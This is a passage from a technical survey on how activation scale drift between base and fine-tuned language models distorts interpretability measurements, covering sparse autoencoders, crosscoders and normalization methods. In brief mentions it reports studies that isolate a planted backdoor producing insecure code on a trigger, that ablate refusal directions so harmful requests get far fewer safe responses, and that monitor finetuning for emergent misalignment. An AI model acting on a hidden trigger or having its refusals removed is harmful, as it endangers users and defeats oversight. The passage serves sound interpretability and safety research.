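A change of scale can switch latents on or off in an SAE with thresholds, which may have affected the latent cosines that Chopra measured during training. Many such SAEs also subtract the threshold from the input, so the activations of latents that stay active don't scale in proportion to the input. Suppose a latent receives an input of 3 and has a threshold of 1, so its activation is 2. If fine-tuning makes every activation vector 1.25 times as long, the input becomes 3.75 and the activation becomes 2.75. Proportional scaling would have given 2.5, so the latent's contribution is 10% too large.

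TopK SAEs are less sensitive, because they keep a fixed number of the largest latents. If the SAE has no offsets, multiplying the input by c multiplies every latent by c and keeps the same ones active, so the relative error is unchanged. But most SAEs first subtract a learned offset b, and

ch − b = c(h − b) + (c − 1)b

The SAE therefore also has to represent a constant vector, (c − 1)b, which was absent from its training data.

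### Base SAEs applied to chat models

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the first widely cited test. They trained separate SAEs on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and of its instruct version, then replaced the instruct model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text.

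The instruct model's prediction loss was 1.70 with its real activations and 10.37 with activations set to zero. The base SAE recovered 98.85% of that gap, and the instruct model's own SAE recovered 99.01%, leaving the loss about 0.10 and 0.09 above its original value, respectively. The percentages are high partly because setting a whole layer to zero is an unrealistically bad baseline, as the team acknowledges. The two SAEs still performed similarly, although the base SAE used more latents per token. Qwen1.5-0.5B gave similar results.

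A low prediction loss is only weak evidence that activation scale stayed the same. If a reconstruction points in the right direction but is too long, RMSNorm removes most of the effect of the extra length, so the loss can stay low while the reconstruction error grows. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports this pattern for a Mistral-7B SAE applied to a version of the model fine-tuned on maths. The unexplained share of the variance rose from 32% to 42%, but the increase in prediction loss caused by using the SAE's reconstructions rose only from 0.15 to 0.16. Errors in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions could also explain this.

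### Outlier norms and the filter

Kissane and colleagues excluded activations with very large norms from most of their tests, because each SAE reconstructed the other model's outliers badly. They first scaled the activations to an average norm of √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and set a cut-off for each model family. For Mistral-7B the cut-off was 200, about three times the average norm of 64. Fewer than 1% of tokens exceeded the cut-offs, and most of these were beginning-of-sequence tokens or others that tend to carry massive activations.

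Even a small relative error on such a token is large in absolute terms. In the Llama-3.2-3B example above, a 5% error on the first token would be about 70% as long as an ordinary activation. When the reconstruction replaces the real activation, this error can also disturb the model's computation for the rest of the text, because later tokens often attend strongly to the first one.

The excluded tokens are also where the base and instruct models differed most visibly. By the published percentages, about 120 in every 100,000 tokens were beginning-of-sequence tokens above the cut-off in both versions of Mistral-7B. The number of newlines above it rose from about 49 in the base model to about 101 in the instruct model, while paragraph symbols fell from about 21 to almost none. In Qwen1.5-0.5B, the share of outliers more than tripled in the instruct model, and all the additional ones were within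 the first ten positions. The cut-off for Qwen was only about 1.6 times the average norm, so a moderate increase in norm could have pushed some of these tokens over it.

The good transfer results therefore apply to ordinary tokens. If a researcher applies the same filter and finds that fine-tuning barely changed the activations, that finding does not cover the tokens whose scale was most likely to change.

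An SAE can fail on outlier tokens even when the base and tuned models' activations have a high cosine similarity. In the study of the maths model, which also covered a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code, the first token's activations had a cosine close to 1 between base and tuned models. SAEs still failed on activations with outlier norms, and the study needed the same kind of filter. At a cosine of 0.999, two vectors of length 600 still differ by about 27 units.

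Brief further training solved the outlier problem. Kissane and colleagues trained their base Mistral SAE on 5 million more activations from the instruct model, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. The updated SAE matched the quality of the instruct SAE on all tokens, without filtering any out, and used fewer active latents. So little training was probably enough because massive activations are nearly constant, which left the SAE only a few new vectors to learn.

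### Failures of transfer

SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B, even with outliers excluded. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large change in the weights, which agrees with the weight comparison described earlier.

The base SAE explained 97% of the variance in the base model but scored −10.27 on the Python version. That score means its squared error was more than eleven times the variance, whereas an SAE that returned the average activation for every token would have scored 0. Scale alone cannot explain this, because the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations was only 0.67. The activity of individual latents also changed. It had an average correlation of 0.39 between the two models, compared with 0.96 for the Mistral pair, and correlation does not depend on uniform scale.

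*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a similar failure in a vision model. After standard fine-tuning, the original SAE's error exceeded the total variance, and CKA with the original activations fell to 0.40. A mean shift could explain the error but not the fall in CKA, so something else changed too, though it may have been only a few outliers.

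### Separating the model from the text

In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues extended the transfer test to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. They trained TopK SAEs on the base models using web text and measured the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained.

The experiment separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the text. Switching the base model from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on the same chat text added another 2% to 3%, for a total of 7% to 8%. The paper does not specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points. A study that compared only the base model on web text with the chat model on chat text would have attributed to fine-tuning about three times the increase it caused. Qwen2.5 showed almost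 no increase, which the team attributes to conversation data in its pretraining.

These SAEs were probably a lenient test of scale drift, because they used TopK selection and the team excluded beginning- and end-of-sequence tokens from training.

Galichin and colleagues then asked why the SAEs transferred. They ran both models on the same web text and selected the tokens, about one in seven, where the cosine similarity between the two models' activations was below 0.9. Even on these tokens, the squared error of the SAE's reconstruction was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. But the two models often activated different latents. The number of shared latents divided by the number active in either model was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, that means 18 to 67 in common. The team concludes that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing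 concepts, which they call feature drift.

The low overlap needs the same check as Chopra's latent cosines. Adding random noise of the same size to the base activations would show how much overlap to expect without any meaningful change.

The paper's correction for scale, which divides each model's activations by their mean squared norm, is also unclear. Taken literally, this would invert a scale difference instead of removing it. Activations 1.25 times as long as the base model's have a mean squared norm 1.5625 times as large, so the division would leave them only 0.8 times as long. The team probably meant to divide by the square root of the mean squared norm, which would have given both models' activations the same scale.

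In a case study on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers picked the 64 latents in each model that responded most to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones. Only five latents were in both sets. Removing a direction built from the chat model's latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's latents cut it only to about 70%. So the base SAE did contain directions that matter for refusal. Only the chat model received its chat template, however, so the format may explain some of the difference between the two sets of latents.

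### What retraining an SAE changes

Further training can repair an SAE's reconstructions without preserving the meaning of its latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) trained models on their own outputs for five generations. The original SAEs reconstructed activations progressively worse in later generations, and training the SAEs further closed most of the gap. But in the Pythia models, probes that used only a few of the repaired SAE's latents still performed worse than before, while probes that used all of them did not. The latents still contained the information, but it was no longer concentrated in the same few.

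Latents also move whenever researchers retrain an SAE, even if the language model has not changed. A researcher who fits a new SAE at each checkpoint therefore needs a baseline to tell how much of the change came from the language model. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* proposes retraining the base SAE on the unchanged base model, using the same recipe, and treating the resulting movement as that baseline.

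### Crosscoders and the decoder-norm score

A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by learning one for both models. It reads the base and chat activations for the same token and computes a single activity fⱼ for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model, and the crosscoder reconstructs both activations from the same activities:

base reconstruction = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(base) + offset(base)

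chat reconstruction = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) + offset(chat)

The original version trains on the sum of both reconstruction errors and an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive:

penalty = μ · Σⱼ fⱼ · (|dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(chat)|)

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base decoder has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore classify latents by comparing the lengths of the two decoders. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

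Δ = ½ · (1 + (|d(chat)| − |d(base)|) / max(|d(chat)|, |d(base)|))

A latent counts as base-only if its score is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Latents with other scores get no label.

Because the two models share each latent's activity, any difference in activation scale has to go into the decoders. If r is the length of the chat decoder divided by that of the base decoder, the score is r/2 when r is below 1 and 1 − 1/(2r) when it is above 1. Suppose the chat model's activations are 1.25 times as long and nobody rescales them. Every r then grows by a factor of 1.25:

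| Ratio r at equal scale | Score at equal scale | Score with chat activations 1.25 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 (base-only) | 0.125 (no label) |
| 0.8 | 0.40 (shared) | 0.50 (shared) |
| 1.0 | 0.50 (shared) | 0.60 (shared) |
| 1.1 | 0.55 (shared) | 0.64 (no label) |
| 4.0 | 0.875 (no label) | 0.90 (chat-only) |

A latent that is equally strong in both models moves from the middle of the shared band to its upper edge. The scales would have to differ fivefold for it to be labeled chat-only. A modest scale drift therefore cannot turn ordinary shared latents into chat-only ones in this way, but it does change the labels of latents near the edges.

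Scale also affects which latents the crosscoder learns. In an example from Minder and colleagues, the crosscoder learns a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, rather than a chat-specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. If the errors are squared and the chat activations are 1.25 times as long, reductions in the chat model count 1.5625 times as much. The shared latent then reduces the total error by 1.54 and the chat-specific one by 1.56, so the crosscoder would learn the chat-specific one instead. Rescaling the activations before training would prevent this, but correcting the decoder lengths afterward would not undo it.

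Minder and colleagues observed larger norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version, and noted that this shifted their scores towards the chat side. They do not report the size of the difference.

### False chat-only latents from the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty can produce false chat-only latents even if both models have the same activation scale. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this happens.

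In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a useful base decoder. For a latent with an activity of 1 whose best decoder length without a penalty is a, minimizing ½(a − x)² + μx gives a length of x = a − μ, or zero if a is smaller than μ. With μ = 0.3, a concept with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 0.7 and 0. Its score is therefore 1, the same as if the base model lacked the concept.

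Scale drift can make complete shrinkage worse. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.28 in the base model and 0.35 in the chat model, only because the chat activations are 1.25 times as long. With the same penalty, the decoder lengths are 0 and 0.05, and the score is again 1. A 25% difference in scale can therefore produce a false chat-only latent when combined with an L1 penalty, but not on its own.

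In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one labelled base-only and the other chat-only. The penalty does not discourage this split, because it depends on decoder lengths and is the same for one latent with two decoders of length 1 as for two latents with one such decoder each. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different texts, so some of them may reflect a real change in when the chat model uses a concept.

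### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each latent was present in each model's activations. For a latent with chat decoder d and activity f(x), they looked for the multiplier β that best fits the activations h(x) of one model, by minimizing

Σₓ |β · f(x) · d − h(x)|²

The solution is

β = Σₓ f(x) · (d · h(x)) / (|d|² · Σₓ f(x)²)

If the latent is either on or off, β is the strength of the concept multiplied by how often it is present when the latent is active. The ratio ν = β(base)/β(chat) is near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have equally. The team also computed the ratio separately on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its errors. A high ratio on the errors points to complete shrinkage, because the crosscoder has failed to reconstruct something present in the base model. A high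 ratio on the reconstructions points to latent decoupling, because other latents are reconstructing the concept.

Researchers trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active at a time. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch of inputs and does not penalize decoder length. BatchTopK also discourages latent decoupling, because two active latents use up two places instead of one. The table counts the latents with a score of at least 0.9 and shows how many of them were false, meaning their ratio was above 0.6. The table also includes four other pairs of models.

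| Models compared | L1, tuned-only | L1, false | BatchTopK, tuned-only | BatchTopK, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

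BatchTopK made no errors on the last two pairs because it labelled nothing as tuned-only, so these results show that it avoids false positives but not that it finds real changes.

Scale drift cannot explain the high rates of false latents in the L1 crosscoders. If the chat activations are 1.25 times as long, a fully shared concept has a ratio of 0.8 instead of 1, so fewer latents exceed the cut-off of 0.6. Correcting for scale would therefore increase the number of false latents.

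The BatchTopK latents also had more effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in half by score. Over the first nine reply tokens they measured, adding the higher-scoring half removed 50% of the difference in predictions, while adding the lower-scoring half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, higher-scoring latents had no more effect than lower-scoring ones.

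### How a cut-off interacts with scale

BatchTopK is the better method, but its count of chat-only latents is much more sensitive to scale. It has no penalty that pushes base decoders to zero, so its chat-only scores lie just above the cut-off. The highest score Minder and colleagues list is 0.953, and the median is below 0.92.

They did not publish the ratio of norms, but if it were 1.25, a latent would need an original score of at least 0.92 to stay in the chat-only band after correction. Judging by the ranks and scores of their example latents, only about 25 to 40 of the 134 BatchTopK latents would qualify. In the L1 crosscoder, at least 85% of the 3,176 latents would.

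Latent scaling confirmed nearly all of the other BatchTopK latents, but researchers should not compare the number of chat-only latents between models or layers without first correcting for scale.

The choice of text also affects the number of chat-only latents. About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents were active mostly on the special tokens of the chat template. An independent L1 crosscoder for the same models and layer, trained without Gemma's chat template, had only 265 chat-only latents, but it was also much smaller, with 16,384 latents in total.

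### Distinguishing scale drift from sparsity artifacts

Scale drift moves the scores of all shared latents in the same direction, while sparsity artifacts push the scores of particular latents to the extremes, so several checks can distinguish the two. The table covers the case where scale drift makes chat activations 1.25 times as long as base activations.

| Check | Shared latent under scale drift | False chat-only latent from the L1 penalty | Genuine chat-specific latent |
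|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-norm score | about 0.6 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Latent-scaling ratio | about 0.8 | well above 0 | near 0 |
| Scores of most other latents | also shifted | centred on 0.5 | centred on 0.5 |
| Retraining with BatchTopK | shift remains | label usually disappears | latent usually still ranks high |
| Dividing chat activations by 1.25 and retraining | shift disappears | label often remains | label remains, unless its score was near the cut-off |

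The median score of the shared latents also gives a rough estimate of the scale difference. If the median m is above 0.5, the estimated ratio of chat to base activation norms is 1/(2(1 − m)), so a median of 0.55 implies that the chat model's activations are about 11% longer. Directly measured norms should agree with this estimate. If they don't, outlier tokens may be distorting the average norm, or fine-tuning may have strengthened some concepts more than others.

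### SAEs trained on activation differences

Crosscoders devote most of their latents to what the two models share. To focus on the changes, *SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025) trained an SAE on the chat activation minus the base activation for the same token. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compared this kind of SAE with a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, adding each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base activations and running the result through the chat model's later layers. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60%. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also found that difference SAEs were much better than crosscoders at isolating a planted behaviour, in which a model wrote insecure database code when it saw a trigger.

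But difference SAEs are the most exposed to uniform scaling. If the chat activation is exactly c times the base activation h, the difference is

ch − h = (c − 1)h

With c = 1.25, the SAE receives a copy of every base activation at a quarter of its size. It would learn latents for French grammar, Python code and everything else the base model represents, and all of them would look like effects of chat training. Scaling can also obscure a real change. If the change is 10% as long as h and at right angles to it, scaling by 1.25 accounts for 86% of the squared difference, so the SAE would use most of its capacity to represent scale.

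Part of the reported 88% may come from correcting the activations' scale. In the test's baseline, the chat model's later layers receive base activations without an added reconstruction. If these activations are shorter than the chat model's own, the later layers' updates change their direction too much. Lengthening them could then improve the predictions without adding any chat-specific concept. Dumas and colleagues used the same layer of the same models in which Minder and colleagues had observed larger chat norms, and their post does not mention a control for this difference. Repeating the baseline with the base activations multiplied by the ratio of chat to base norms would show how much of the gap comes from scale.

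Latent scaling offers some protection. A difference latent that only represents scaling by 1.25 has a β of 4 in the base model and 5 in the chat model, so its ratio is 0.8. Dumas and colleagues also ran a test using only the latents with ratios below 0.3, which excludes such cases. In a small difference SAE with 2,304 latents, these closed 37% of the gap, while all the latents together closed 82%. The difference between these figures does not measure the effect of scale, because much of it could come from concepts that both models have but the chat model uses more strongly.

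A related method for LoRA has the same weakness. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth, 2026) trains SAEs on the difference between adapted and base activations. It equates this difference with the adapter's output, BAx, where B and A are the adapter's two matrices and x is their input. The two are equal for a single adapted matrix if both models give it the same input. In later layers, earlier adapters have already changed the input, so the difference also includes the effects of those changes. And if an adapter's output points in the same direction as the original output, it changes only the scale, but the SAE still represents it as new content.

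## Tests of normalization methods

Many of the controls missing from the experiments above would rescale one model's activations before comparing them with the other's. Researchers can do this in at least six ways, some of which also remove real effects of fine-tuning.

### Six methods and what they remove

In the table, h is an activation vector, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The matrix contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates.

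| Method | Formula | Removes | Leaves | Can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit length per token | h / \|h\| | all differences in norm, token by token | direction, outlier coordinates | any information in the norm |
| One factor per model and layer | h / s, where s is the root-mean-square (RMS) or median norm | uniform scaling | everything else, including uneven growth across tokens | the common factor, unless the researcher reports it |
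| Standardization with the base model's statistics | (h − μ_base) / σ_base | the dominance of coordinates that vary most in the base model | every change between checkpoints | nothing, but it magnifies coordinates that hardly varied in the base model |
| Standardization with each model's own statistics | (h − μ_own) / σ_own | uniform scaling, separate scaling of coordinates, mean shifts | rotation | real changes in a coordinate's mean or spread |
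| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ) | all differences in variance and all correlations between coordinates | rotation | the difference between strong and weak directions |
| Removal of outliers | drop tokens with \|h\| above a limit, or drop chosen coordinates | the influence of extreme values | the scale of everything else | whatever fine-tuning changed in the dropped part |

Scaling activations to unit length is similar to the model's own normalization. RMSNorm with gains of 1 returns the same unit vector multiplied by √d, so this method discards only the activation's length, which RMSNorm removes before the next sublayer. Like RMSNorm, it is sensitive to outlier coordinates.

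When researchers normalize by a single factor, the choice between RMS and median norm matters a great deal. In the 20-token Llama-3.2-3B prompt described above, the median norm is about 42, but the first token's very long vector raises the RMS norm to 139. If fine-tuning made the other 19 vectors 20% longer, the median would rise by 20% and the RMS norm by only 2%, so dividing by the RMS norm would leave almost all of the scale drift in place.

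Standardizing with the base model's statistics applies the same subtraction and division to both models' activations, so it cannot remove a difference between them, but it can exaggerate one. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the base model, a shift of 0.05 becomes five standard deviations.

The statistics used for normalization can also change a result. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports an example from a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Recalculating the statistics stored in a normalization layer, without changing any weights, raised the embeddings' effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions they occupy, from 11.9 to 18.6. In a corrected version of the model, recalculation raised it from 16.5 to 67.8. Researchers who standardize activations should therefore compute the statistics once, keep them fixed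 and publish them.

Whitening can destroy all the information in a small sample. If a researcher whitens activations from 1,000 prompts in a space of 4,096 coordinates, using statistics from those same prompts, every prompt normally ends up equally far from every other, so any two models treated this way would have a CKA of 1.

A comparison that excludes outlier tokens must exclude the same tokens from both models. Suppose a rule drops tokens whose norm is more than three times the median, and fine-tuning raises the norm of newlines from 2.5 to 3.5 times the median. The rule would keep newlines in the base model and drop them in the tuned model, so the two averages would cover different text. Dropping a token from both models if its norm exceeds the limit in either one avoids this. Deleting outlier dimensions is riskier because they can carry task information, as they did in GPT-2 after classification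 training.

### One factor per layer

Reblitz-Richardson's noise test, described earlier, is the most direct test of normalizing by a single factor per layer. Dividing the noise by each layer's RMS removed most of the apparent advantage of late layers over early ones.

The correction mattered as much between checkpoints. From step 4,000 to step 36,000 of pretraining, the average noise level at which probes failed fell from 18.3 to 4.7, mostly because the activations became smaller. In multiples of the RMS, the level rose slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. Without the correction, the representations would seem to have become about four times as fragile.

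Reblitz-Richardson treats comparisons within a layer as safe without rescaling. One such comparison is between three models fine-tuned with LoRA from the same early checkpoint. One model was trained on fables and fairy tales, one on short declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on prose by Darwin. Probes reached between 74% and 75% accuracy on all three, but the model trained on declarations tolerated the least noise.

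The paper argues that scale was fixed because the models share a checkpoint and the comparison matches their layers. But they share only their starting point. An addendum in the second version of the paper measured their scale and found that it differed. The declarative model's RMS was about 10% lower on average and 15% to 20% lower in the deep layers. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the experiment with a more precise estimate of the noise level:

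| Measurement | Declarative model | Two natural-text models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean RMS activation | 2.21 | 2.42 and 2.45 |
| Noise level at which the probe fails, raw | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 |
| Same level in multiples of the RMS | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

The declarative model is still the most fragile after the correction, but the evidence is weaker. The 95% interval for its difference from the fable model is 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

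Scale explains a little over a quarter of the gap in noise level. The declarative model's raw noise level was 29% and 37% below those of the other two models, and after rescaling it was 22% and 27% below. The addendum says that rescaling removed about two thirds of the gap, because the difference fell from 1.34 to 0.44. This overstates the effect, because the first number is in activation units and the second is in multiples of the RMS. Dividing any gap by an RMS of about 2.3 more than halves it, even if both models have the same scale.

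That still shows that comparisons between checkpoints need rescaling, even within one layer and after only 1,000 steps of LoRA training.

The addendum also describes an error that rescaling can introduce. The original test used only five noise levels and assigned the highest, 10, to every layer where the probe never failed. Dividing 10 by an RMS of 2.21 gives 4.5, and dividing it by 2.42 gives 4.1, so the declarative model appeared more robust in those layers only because its activations were smaller. Across all layers, this reversed the ranking of the models. Researchers should therefore rescale the activations or the noise before the measurement, rather than rescale a result that was capped at the highest noise level tested.

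### Unit length per token

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tested unit-length normalization in a detector for harmful prompts. For each layer, the detector computes a direction that separates harmful from safe prompts and projects the last token's activation onto it. A small classifier then classifies the prompt by how the projections change across layers, such as how steadily they rise. The table gives the F1 score averaged over eight benchmarks. F1 balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms.

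| Scaled to unit length | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Direction only | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Direction and activation | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Full normalization raised F1 by 1.8 to 2.3 points. A gain is plausible because activation norms grow with depth. If the cosine between a prompt's activation and the harm direction stays at 0.1 while the activation's norm grows from 10 to 80, its projection rises from 1 to 8, so the classifier's input rises with depth for a reason unrelated to harm.

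But this result is about layers within one model. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained a new detector for each instruction-tuned model and never applied one to a different checkpoint, so the gain doesn't show that normalizing to unit length makes a base model comparable with its chat version.

A detector in the study that used only the first token scored 80.6 on Llama, which is a reason for caution about differences of two points. In these models, the first token's activation cannot depend on later tokens, so either the detector relied on how the prompts begin or the set-up had a flaw.

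Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, found that scaling each token's activation vector to unit length helps independent component analysis (ICA) converge. ICA searches for directions along which activations are distributed least like a normal distribution. The standard algorithm whitens the activations first and often fails to converge, partly because a few tokens have very large norms. With a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, scaling before whitening raised the number of layers where the algorithm converged from 2 to 8 of 12. Under a looser criterion that ignores the slowest 5% of directions, the number rose from 6 to 10.

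The benefit of scaling depended on the sample. With 100,000 activations, the algorithm reached a stable fit in seven layers with or without it. The test covered one model at a time, so a stable fit does not show that comparisons between models would be accurate.

Liu and Han acknowledge that their method loses information about activation norms. They argue that the directions remain useful, and their annotators could label 142 of 150 directions chosen at random from three models. However, the loss makes the method unsuitable for studying scale drift. If fine-tuning doubled the norm of every newline token's activation without changing its direction, ICA on unit-length activations would give the same result for both checkpoints.

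### Whitening and per-coordinate scaling

Mohammad and Bayazıt's harm directions can also be used to test whitening. The simplest direction is the difference between the average harmful and average safe activation. Multiplying this difference by the inverse of the covariance within each class corrects for directions in which prompts vary for other reasons, and is equivalent to whitening the activations before taking the difference. The table compares ways of estimating the covariance.

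| Correction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Variance of each coordinate only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| Full covariance, unmodified | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Full covariance with shrinkage | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Unmodified whitening cost about 25 points because it enormously magnifies directions that hardly vary in the sample, and those are mostly noise. Shrinkage prevents this by mixing the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

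Σ′ = (1 − α)Σ + α · (average variance) · I

Whitening with shrinkage scored at most 0.8 points higher than no correction. Scaling each coordinate separately, as standardization does, scored slightly lower than no correction. These scores measure how well a direction detects harm within one model. Distance and CKA scores between checkpoints give outlier coordinates more weight than a detector does, so standardization could help them more. But the results are a good reason never to whiten without shrinkage.

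### Current practice in cross-model work

Teams that compare models directly have settled on simpler corrections. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained crosscoders on pairs of models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They rescaled the activations of both models to a median norm of

√((d₁ + d₂)/2)

where d₁ and d₂ are the models' numbers of coordinates. The target is 64 when both models have 4,096. This gives the two models similar weight in the training objective. In a crosscoder for a base model and its chat version, it would also remove the uniform scaling that shifts decoder-norm scores.

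The training objective also excluded any activation with a norm more than twice the median of its batch. Norms in Qwen reached ten times the median, especially at the first token. Using the median makes the scaling factor robust to such tokens, and the cut-off keeps them from dominating the reconstruction error. However, the resulting crosscoder gives little information about how the two models differ at the first token.

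Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained networks to predict one model's activations from another's, for 42 ordered pairs of models. They normalized each layer's activations by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed over all of that layer's values. This keeps layers with large activations from dominating the training objective. Because the method uses one scaling factor per layer rather than one per coordinate, outlier coordinates remain as dominant as before.

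They then reversed the normalization, using the target layer's statistics, before inserting the predicted activations into the target model or reporting errors. Steering requires this step because a vector left on the normalized scale would be too strong or too weak relative to the target's activations.

The third approach divides by the base model's norm. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked four models during LoRA training to predict when narrow training would make them misaligned in general. Every ten steps, they averaged the activations for 115 neutral prompts and projected the average onto seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. They then divided the change since the start of training by the norm of the starting model's average activation:

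(average at step k − average at step 0) · direction / |average at step 0|

The norms of the four starting models differed by a factor of about 80, so raw changes would not have been comparable between them. Dividing each change by the starting model's norm adjusts for this difference. The divisor is constant within a run, so any growth during training remains visible. On held-out training data, the monitor missed 1.8% of the checkpoints with high rates of misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others.

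### Base statistics or each model's own

Researchers disagree most about which model's means and standard deviations to use. Tsatsos standardized every tuned model's activations with the base model's statistics, which keeps real changes in scale visible. This method also matches how a monitor works if nobody updates it after fine-tuning.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes on several models' activations and standardized each model's activations separately, using all of its examples, both honest and manipulated. Without this step, a probe could identify a model by the scale of its activations. If most of that model's training examples were manipulated, the probe could then score well by identifying the model rather than by detecting manipulation.

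Both approaches are sound for their purposes. In the audit study, each model has both honest and manipulated examples, so standardizing each model separately removes the difference between models but keeps the difference between the two kinds of example. In a comparison of a base model with its chat version, the difference between models may be the result of interest. Suppose chat training doubles the standard deviation of a coordinate that tracks refusals and increases that of every other coordinate by 20%. If the chat model's activations are standardized with the base model's statistics, their standard deviations are 2 for the refusal coordinate and 1.2 for the others. If they are standardized with the chat model's own statistics, the standard deviations are all 1, and the change in the refusal coordinate disappears. Dividing 2 and 1.2 by the ratio of the models' median norms gives about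 1.67 and 1, which removes the common increase and keeps the change specific to the refusal coordinate.

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor is an extreme case. It measures the change in the average activation over 115 prompts, so subtracting each checkpoint's own average over those prompts would have made every change exactly zero.

The size of that change was also informative. In Llama and Gemma, harmless maths training and harmful medical training moved the average in almost the same direction but by different distances, so scaling each change to unit length would have made the two runs look alike. Distance alone did not predict how often a model gave misaligned answers, however. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main direction, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Under full fine-tuning, the distance stopped growing within the first ten steps.

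A model's own statistics can also understate a real improvement. Suppose two equally large groups of prompts have average scores a distance g apart, with a standard deviation of s within each group. The standard deviation over all prompts is √(s² + g²/4), so the standardized gap is

g / √(s² + g²/4)

If s is 2 and fine-tuning doubles g from 4 to 8, the standardized gap rises by only 26%, from 1.41 to 1.79. The standardized gap can never exceed 2, however far apart the groups move.

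A checkpoint's own statistics also depend on the mix of prompts used to compute them. If harmless prompts score 0 and harmful prompts score 4, the average is 2 when half the prompts are harmful and 0.4 when a tenth are. Two identical models would therefore look different after standardization if a researcher computed their statistics on different mixes.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows how the choice of divisor can hide an effect within a single model. The study measured the activation differences between paired prompts in Llama 2-7B-Chat, on datasets that were easy and hard to steer. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Dividing the lengths of the differences by the length of the steering vector visibly separated the datasets. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so the steering vector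 is short and the ratio is high. Dividing the lengths by their own average instead gave every dataset a mean of 1, which removed the contrast.

In Tsatsos's study, the choice of statistics hardly changed the angle between safety directions. It would probably affect probe scores more, because a fixed threshold depends on both the mean and the spread.

Researchers should normalize activations with the base model's statistics to measure how far they have moved from the base model's, and with each model's own statistics to test whether the fine-tuned model still distinguishes the same inputs. Reporting both results takes little extra work, and a large gap between them indicates that much of the change is in the mean or spread of individual coordinates.

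### A worked comparison of a base and a chat model

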